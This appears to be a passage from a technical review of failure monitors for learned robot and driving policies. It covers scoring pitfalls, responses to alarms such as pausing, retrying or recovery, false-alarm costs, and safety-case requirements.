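Common ways of scoring monitors can hide this trade-off. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a warning at any point in a failed run as correct. If a monitor fires at the first step and the robot drops a cup 300 steps later for an unrelated reason, the warning counts as a very early detection.

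Mahato and Ren's results show that warning time can be misleading by itself. They also tested a cruder monitor that used only the difference between the average features of failed and successful runs. In runs with the black rectangle where the robot paused at each warning, the cruder monitor had an AUROC of 0.612, compared with 0.815 for the probe, both at layer 16. Yet the cruder monitor warned earlier, 375 steps before failure compared with 182 for the probe. The probe gave about ten warnings per run, so frequent alarms may explain much of its warning time too.

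*FailureSpot* (2026) offers a better measurement. It labels each run by hand, frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly went wrong and when it recovered, if it did. It then compares the monitor's accuracy and alarm time at several conformal thresholds. With these labels, an alarm long before the mistake no longer counts in the monitor's favour, but a monitor that can predict a mistake before it becomes visible is also penalised.

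### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

The right threshold depends on what the agent does when the alarm goes off. Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response. With the braking assumed in the Uber example, halving a car's speed from 20 metres per second cuts its stopping distance from about 29 metres to about 7. A false alarm causes a short delay, so an engineer can let the monitor slow the car on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for an emergency stop. However, slowing suddenly on a busy road has its own risks.

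Stopping is often safe for a robot arm above a table, but a drone can't switch off its motors in midair, and a car that stops in a freeway lane becomes an obstacle. Even after a safe stop, the policy may not resume properly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark that disturbs robots during a task, compares carrying on with three other responses. "Hold" pauses the robot, "retry" replays the actions from an undisturbed run, and "reset" returns the arm to its position before the disturbance. The benchmark appears to have triggered each response itself, so its results apply to a nearly perfect alarm.

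The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 under four of the 20 disturbances.

| Disturbance | Carry on | Hold | Retry | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 50.4 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 49.4 |
| Camera moves | 16.3 | 93.1 | 98.8 | 15.0 |
| Robot loses the object it is carrying | 65.3 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 56.9 |
| Instruction is reworded | 94.2 | 93.1 | 99.4 | 90.0 |

Replaying old actions works almost perfectly when only the camera has moved, because the replay doesn't use camera images. It never works when the object has moved, because the arm reaches for the object's old position. An alarm that signals only that something is unusual therefore doesn't give the robot enough information to decide whether to replay old actions.

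π0.5 succeeded between 89% and 98% of the time after a pause, whatever the disturbance. Those rates look too high, because pausing shouldn't help a robot find an object that has moved for good. The disturbance may have ended during the pause in these tests. When the only disturbance was a reworded instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 95.4% of the time if it carried on but 48.8% if it paused, so a single false alarm could halve its chance of success.

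Asking a person for help takes up their attention. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 raises one false alarm an hour and a remote operator needs 30 seconds to handle each, false alarms alone will occupy more than eight operators full time. Hodge and colleagues, like Mascha, warn that false alarms erode operators' trust. A person may also need time to understand the scene, so asking for help suits an agent that can first slow down or wait safely.

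The agent can also switch to a second controller. One design that Hodge and colleagues review calculates which states the system could reach within a short time, and switches to a safety controller if any of them might be unsafe. This requires building and testing the second controller, which will often be slower or less capable. The second controller also must not depend on the part that has failed. If a scratched lens caused the alarm, a backup controller that uses the same camera and encoder may make the same mistake.

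### Recovery is harder than detection

The most ambitious response is to fix the problem and continue. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that perform three skills in a row, such as opening a drawer, placing a bowl on a plate and putting another bowl in a cabinet. The individual skills succeeded 79% of the time from their usual starting positions. But on the ten hardest sequences, the robot completed all three skills only 7.6% of the time, largely because one skill left the scene in a state that did not appear in the next skill's training data.

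One monitor passes the camera image through a frozen DINOv3 encoder. A small added network, or head, of about a million parameters uses the features to estimate how much of the current skill the robot has completed. The monitor detects stalls by raising an alarm when this estimate stops rising. It took 6.1 milliseconds per frame, well within the 50 milliseconds available for each control step. It reached an AUROC of 0.903, and at the chosen threshold it caught 95% of the stalls with a false-alarm rate of 7%. A monitor based on a model's error in predicting the next image did worse than chance, because the next image is very easy to predict when the robot is stuck.

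After an alarm, a second learned policy tries to return the drawer to its usual position, and then the original skill resumes. Wagh and colleagues also trained the skills further on the scenes that result. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot completed all three skills.

| Response | Success |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 7.6% |
| Return the arm to its start and retry | 12.9% |
| Restore the drawer and resume with retrained skills | 26.5% |
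| Restore the whole scene perfectly in the simulator | 51.8% |

The quality of the recovery limited success, so better detection would not have closed the remaining gap. When Wagh and colleagues replaced the monitor with the exact times at which one skill ended and the next began, success was 22.6%, slightly lower than with the learned monitor. All eight attempts sampled from the original policy in these states also failed.

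Recovery can also do harm. In one sequence, the next skill had to operate the drawer, so restoring the drawer undid useful work, and success fell from 32% without recovery to 21% with it. The system must account for what the next skill requires as well as what looks unusual.

The monitor was much weaker on a real robot arm, where its AUROC was 0.63 on new runs with familiar objects and 0.67 with unfamiliar ones. Neither result was clearly better than chance. It caught half the failures and had a false-alarm rate of 26%. Wagh and colleagues attribute the weak results to the outside camera, which often couldn't show that a grasp had failed, and suggest adding a wrist camera and gripper sensors. The recovery policy rescued 3 of 21 flagged attempts, while none of 19 succeeded without it.

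*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) found an even larger gap between detection and recovery. The agent was a simulated two-legged walker controlled from images, and Zhao made its torso three or five times as heavy. A Mahalanobis distance on features from a frozen encoder detected the change with an AUROC of at least 0.99. With a threshold that flagged 5% of normal data, it caught more than 95% of the shifted data, including data from torso weights that Zhao had not used for calibration. The heavier torso probably made the walker move very differently, so the monitor may have been detecting the failure itself rather than an early sign of it.

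Several ways of adapting to the heavier torso damaged the walker's normal performance. Retraining the controller lowered its score on the normal task by 20 to 50 points, and adding one general correction to every action lowered it by 410. Zhao's best method left the original controller unchanged and added a small correction, trained for the particular shift, only when the detector fired. This didn't significantly change performance on the normal task, and it reliably raised scores with the heavier torsos by 5 to 8 points. The gain was still small, given that the original controller scored only about 26 with the heavier torsos, compared with more than 900 under mild changes such as lower friction.

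The features also could not distinguish one shift from another. They separated normal from shifted data easily, but eight methods did little or no better than chance at separating the known weights from new ones. The system could therefore correct for the wrong problem and make matters worse. To choose a response, it may need other sensors or a classifier trained on particular faults, in addition to the feature monitor.

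### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even an early alarm may not prevent a failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of the simulator and the policy throughout each run, then restarted at least four times from each saved state. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. Only 14 of the 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs contained a recoverable state if the policy carried on as normal. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre, in which it froze, released any object it was holding, backed away and tried again. In the other 32 runs, neither response met the 50% threshold from any saved state, however early. With other policies and tasks, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

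Whether stopping the robot and starting again saves time depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. Suppose one run in ten fails. A successful run takes 100 steps, a failed one continues to a limit of 220, and resetting the scene takes as long as 1,000 steps. A perfect detector that stops every failing run at once saves 220 steps per failure, or 22 steps per run on average. A false alarm at the start of a good run adds a reset and a new attempt, for a net loss of about 1,136 steps. The detector therefore loses more time than it saves if it flags over 2.2% of the good runs. If it detects failures only halfway to the limit, the break-even rate falls to 1.1%.

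*RESCUE* reports a similar limit for its main simulations, where the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal, immediate detector. The real monitors included simple rules and SAFE-style networks that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal features. Conventional measures of accuracy and timing favoured these monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues accounted for the downsides of acting on the alarms, none of 15 comparisons favoured a monitor over never intervening.

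This calculation suits tasks in which failure only wastes time. If each failure in the example also did damage as bad as ten resets, the perfect detector could flag about half the good runs and still be worthwhile. Engineers should therefore accept many more false alarms on a robot that works near people than on one that only needs to sort blocks quickly.

### What a safety case requires

Developers of safety-critical systems usually have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues explain how a monitor fits into this process. Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may work. They then examine how each component could contribute to an accident and set specific safety requirements for it. A useful requirement for a feature monitor might be to raise an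 alarm at least three seconds before a car reaches a vehicle hidden by glare, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 could still fail to do this.

Three international standards for road vehicles divide the problem in a similar way. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't capable enough, such as when a working camera can't see through glare. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components. A feature monitor could help protect against glare, but its developers would also have to consider what happens if the monitor fails.

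Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should still work under black ones. A monitor that doesn't account for the task may stop the robot there unnecessarily. But if the safety case covers only certain conditions, the developers can't claim that the robot is safe outside them, even if it seems to work. The monitor therefore needs to distinguish changes that are irrelevant to the task from conditions that the safety case doesn't cover.

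The safety case must also cover what follows an alarm. For every alert, developers should specify the immediate action, how they will assess the effect and how they will correct the cause. They also need the monitor's worst-case running time, which few papers report. A figure such as 6.1 milliseconds per frame doesn't show that the alarm will always arrive in time. Developers must update the safety case if they retrain the policy or the monitor, or if the environment changes.

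Independent testers should check the model before deployment, and they need many examples to show that a monitor is highly reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of cases of a given hazard, they need 59 independent examples without a miss, and to show that it catches at least 99.9%, they need 2,995.
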